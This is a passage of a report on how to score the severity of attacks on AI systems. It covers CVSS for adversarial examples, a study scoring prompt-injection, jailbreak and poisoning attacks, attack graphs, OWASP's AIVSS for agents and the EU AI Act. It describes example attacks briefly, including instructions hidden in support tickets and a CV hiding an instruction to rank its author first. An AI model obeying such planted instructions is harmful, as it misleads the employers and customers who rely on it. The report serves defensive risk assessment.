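| **Base score** | **10.0** | | **2.5** | |

For the note, exploitability is $8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89$. The damage is $D = 1 - 0.44 \times 0.44 = 0.806$, which gives an impact of about 5.76. Exploitability and impact add up to 9.64. Multiplying by 1.08 gives 10.4, which the formula caps at 10.0.

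Spring and colleagues doubted this score, which seemed out of line with the scores of other flaws. An algorithm has so many uses that a "reasonable" worst case is hard to define. They could not tell whether the flaw was exceptionally bad or CVSS was the wrong tool, but they suspected the latter because people had already complained that CVSS works badly for industrial control systems, medical devices and robots.

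Another problem is that the worst answers come from different products. Easy network access fits an online service, while the crash comes from a demonstration in which someone put stickers on a road. If a scorer classed the stickers as a physical attack and left the other answers unchanged, the score would be 7.3. A scorer can reach 10.0 without identifying any product that combines anonymous network access with control of a vehicle, though one may exist.

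### The same weakness in a photo tool

The photo tool runs on a shared family computer and has no network connection. An attacker with an ordinary account uses a surrogate model to prepare an altered picture and puts it in the folder, and the tool files it in the wrong album. Exploitability is $8.22 \times 0.55 \times 0.44 \times 0.62 \times 0.85 \approx 1.05$ and the impact is $6.42 \times 0.22 \approx 1.41$. The sum is 2.46, which rounds up to 2.5.

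The score would still be 2.5 if the attacker had no account and emailed the picture to the owner. The attack would then need no privileges, but the owner would have to save the picture, so the weights 0.62 and 0.85 would swap.

Both the access and the consequences matter here. Starting from 10.0, changing only the scope and the damage gives 5.3. Changing only the attack vector, complexity and privileges gives 7.5. (Low privileges have a weight of 0.68 when scope is changed.)

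An owner who wanted to keep the published score of 10.0 as the base could enter the photo tool's answers as environmental metrics and would again get 2.5. If wrong albums hardly mattered to the family, they could set the importance of integrity to low, which gives 1.8. Setting it to high gives 3.2. So CVSS can show that the two deployments differ if someone fills in the metrics for a particular product, but it can't show by how much. The invented photo app and recycling plant at the start of this report differed in expected harm by a factor of more than six thousand, which a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of a tenth can't represent.

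### Do the scores tell attacks apart?

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tests whether existing scoring systems distinguish between attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan collected 56 published attacks, eight of each of seven types, including prompt injection, evasion and poisoning. They scored each attack with CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which gives a decision such as "defer" or "immediate" instead of a number.

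Three language models did the scoring, and the researchers averaged the answers and checked the reasoning. For the systems with numerical scores, they measured how much the scores varied relative to their mean. For CVSS and SSVC, whose answers are categories, they used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attacks that got answer $i$. Entropy is zero if all the attacks get the same answer and highest if the answers are evenly spread. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, so its entropy was 0.13 bits, whereas four equally common answers would give 2 bits. Privileges and user interaction were mostly "none". Only attack complexity varied much. All eight evasion attacks scored either 7.5 or 5.9, and the scores differed only because of complexity. SSVC was no better at distinguishing attacks, since it recommended immediate action on seven of the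 eight prompt injections.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the traditional systems are inadequate for these attacks and that the field needs more flexible metrics. They may be right, but their experiment is weak evidence. Little variation in the scores is a fault only if the attacks differ in severity, which they did not measure independently. They also scored attacks in general rather than attacks on particular products. The attack vector would vary more if they scored the same prompt injection in a public chatbot and in an assistant that reads only files on a disconnected laptop.

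The models that assigned the scores may also be unreliable. GPT-4o first gave two attacks identical scores on the OWASP Risk Rating and changed them when the researchers asked for distinct evaluations, so the request may have created some of the variation. To check the models, the researchers had them score nine known software flaws. Their CVSS answers matched the official ones for seven flaws and differed on one metric for each of the other two, but the official scores were public, so the models may have seen them in training. Some of the arithmetic also looks wrong. Two jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) have a listed score of 7.2, but their listed answers give 5.8.

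### Following an attack through a production system

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, had already proposed a method that starts from the system. They complain that the usual robustness-testing software measures how well attacks work against a model without accounting for where the model is deployed. Ordinary risk-assessment tools have the opposite fault. They record which programs run on each computer but not what those programs do, so they treat a change to training data like a change to any other file.

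They list 15 components of a production system, from the data store to the software that monitors the finished model. They also list 11 kinds of access, from access to the whole pipeline to the ability to place an object in front of a camera.

One of the method's two parts is a severity score for each attack technique, which depends on the opinions of security experts. The experts compare the attributes of attacks in pairs, and a standard technique called the analytic hierarchy process turns these comparisons into weights. If they judged one attribute twice as important as a second and four times as important as a third, the weights would be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

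The other part is an attack graph, a map of the steps by which an attacker could move through a network. An ordinary graph might stop once the attacker breaks into a file server through an unpatched program. Bitton and colleagues extended an existing tool, MulVAL, so that the graph can also show the attacker altering training data on that server, the altered data changing the model, and the model's output controlling something on another computer. This matters more in production than in research, because production systems often retrain their models automatically on fresh data, so poisoned data can reach the model without anyone starting a training run.

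An attack graph includes much of the context that a CVSS base score leaves out, and a system's owner can use the graph to find the easiest step to block. Building one requires a detailed and current map of the system. The severity scores still depend on expert judgement, and experts may overlook the same problems.

### Scoring what an agent can do

In 2026, OWASP, a foundation for software security, published version 0.8 of AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents. It starts with a CVSS score and adds points for what the agent can do. The CVSS score has to come from version 4.0, so neither score in the table above would be valid input. Version 4.0 replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to the systems beyond it.

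The scorer then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, for "absent", "limited" and "full". If $B$ is the baseline, $F$ the sum of the factors, $T$ a threat multiplier and $M$ a mitigation factor,

$$\text{AIVSS} = \Big(B + (10-B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\Big) \times M$$

The agent factors raise the score part of the way from the baseline to 10. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

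Suppose a company uses a language model to read support tickets, and any customer with an account can hide instructions in a ticket. The attack works over the network, is easy to carry out, needs no action by staff and does slight damage to integrity. OWASP's document gives a flaw with these characteristics a baseline score of 5.3. One version of the product only summarises tickets, while the other changes the company's live servers to fix the problems customers report. The factor scores below are this report's own.

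| Factor | Read-only assistant | Production agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 0 | 1 |
| Range and power of tools | 0 | 1 |
| Natural language controls its actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Uses signals from its surroundings | 0 | 1 |
| Output varies for the same input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decisions are hard to trace | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remembers past sessions | 0 | 1 |
| Can take on other identities | 0 | 0.5 |
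| Works with other agents | 0 | 0.5 |
| Can modify itself | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Sum** | **1.5** | **7.5** |

With the default values $T = 0.97$ and $M = 1$, the assistant scores $5.3 + 4.7 \times 0.15 \times 0.97 \approx 6.0$, which is in the "medium" band. The agent scores $5.3 + 4.7 \times 0.75 \times 0.97 \approx 8.7$, which is "high". The order is plausible, and a team with time to fix only one would choose the agent.

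Holding the baseline fixed simplifies the comparison but makes it somewhat artificial. An agent that can change servers can damage systems beyond itself, and CVSS 4.0 already rates that damage. A careful scorer would therefore raise the agent's baseline and then count its tools again among the ten factors. OWASP's own example of tool misuse does both. Its baseline is 9.4, only 0.6 below the maximum of 10, and the ten factors together raise the score to 9.9.

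### Where the weights come from

The ten factors count equally, so variable output adds as much to the score as unrestricted access to a company's servers. Removing all the production agent's tools would lower its score only from 8.7 to 8.3 if the other factors stayed the same. Yet removing just one permission can make a theft impossible, as the previous section explained. A fair scorer would also lower some other factors, but the formula probably still gives permissions too little weight.

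The mitigation factor is also hard to justify. OWASP doesn't let it fall below 0.67, arguing that no safeguard can remove all the risk an agent adds. But the factor multiplies the whole score, including the baseline, which OWASP calls a floor. With strong safeguards, the read-only assistant scores 4.0, below its baseline of 5.3, and the production agent scores 5.8, slightly less than the assistant scores without any. OWASP says the 0.67 value is provisional and was set by consensus among the designers, and it plans to calibrate the value as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

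The main empirical evidence OWASP offers is a December 2025 survey in which its contributors ranked ten broad risks to agents. They put access control failures first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of the agent's goals. In OWASP's ten worked examples, access control scores 9.7, but critical systems come seventh with 9.2 and goal manipulation comes last with 7.1. The two lists need not agree, since each example is a single scenario and the contributors ranked whole categories. Still, the survey does little to validate the weights, because it measured the opinions of people who had helped build the system and did not ask them to compare 0.67 with other values.

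OWASP tells users not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are "critical". But seven of its ten examples are critical and the other three are high, so the severity bands may not help much with setting priorities. The weights would have to be validated against outcomes, for instance by scoring a few hundred deployed agents and checking a year later whether those with higher scores had suffered more attacks or more damaging ones.

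For now, the list of factors seems more useful than the total score. When the agent factors contribute most of the score, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before patching the flaw. This is good advice whatever the exact weights are. OWASP's project team is also working on a version of SSVC for agents. In 2020, Spring and colleagues suggested using SSVC for machine-learning flaws because they thought it would be easier to adapt than CVSS.

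### Deciding whether to use AI at all

Severity scores help owners decide how urgently to act on a flaw in an existing system. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) proposes that organisations also consider attacks before deployment, using "AI suitability tests". These tests assess how vulnerable an application would be, how much harm an attack could do, and whether a method without AI could do the job. Organisations would use the results to decide how much to rely on AI, if at all.

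For the recycling plant, the first two questions lead to the estimate of £3,000 a year in expected harm. The alternative might be a worker who picks out batteries by hand, which would cost far more, so the classifier passes. A prison choosing a system to open its gates could reject a model that is just as easy to fool, because the harm is greater and a guard with a key is a workable substitute.

The tests are part of a wider compliance programme that Comiter modelled on the security rules for card payments. The programme would also cover making attacks harder and planning the response to them. Regulators would make it compulsory for government uses, for companies selling AI to the government, and for private uses where an attack would have severe consequences for society. It would be optional for other uses, to avoid holding back innovation.

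Comiter thus bases the duty to comply mainly on the harm an attack could do. This makes sense if the weakness is inherent in the algorithms, as Comiter argues, because products would then differ little in susceptibility. But a test before deployment has to rely on guesses about how the system will be used. If the plant later let the same classifier stop the conveyor belt whenever it saw a hand, someone would have to remember to repeat the test.

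### Duties that depend on the intended purpose

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts its heaviest technical duties on high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. One group of high-risk systems is intended for uses listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. The other group consists of systems that are safety components of regulated products such as lifts, or are regulated products themselves, where the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

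Suppose a company sells a language model that ranks short texts. The high-risk duties don't apply when a cooking site uses it to rank recipes, but they do apply if the company sells the same weights as a tool for ranking job applications. An employer who buys the general version and turns it into a recruitment tool can take on the provider's duties, because the Act treats someone who changes a system's purpose in this way as its provider.

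Article 10 requires the provider's data governance to suit the system's intended purpose and to cover where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of that purpose. These requirements cover what this report calls data provenance and label integrity. They don't include proof that nobody tampered with the data, which a provider that trained on a web crawl would find very hard to give.

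Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It requires measures "where appropriate" against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components and adversarial examples, and these measures must fit the circumstances and the risks. On a natural reading, the article covers a CV in which an applicant has hidden an instruction to rank them first. The provider could strip out invisible text and show recruiters the passages behind each ranking.

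The Act sets no minimum robust accuracy, and a single minimum would make little sense for both a lift and a recruitment tool. But the word "appropriate" gives providers little guidance until technical standards or court decisions define it more precisely.

The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

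These two articles do not cover some of the systems that attackers have most reason to fool. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation, and the Act only requires the EU to take its high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation. The list of high-risk uses excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, as well as the verification of travel documents, so it probably does not cover passport gates that compare a face with a passport photograph. Under the Act's preamble, components used only for cybersecurity are not safety components, which would exclude most malware filters.
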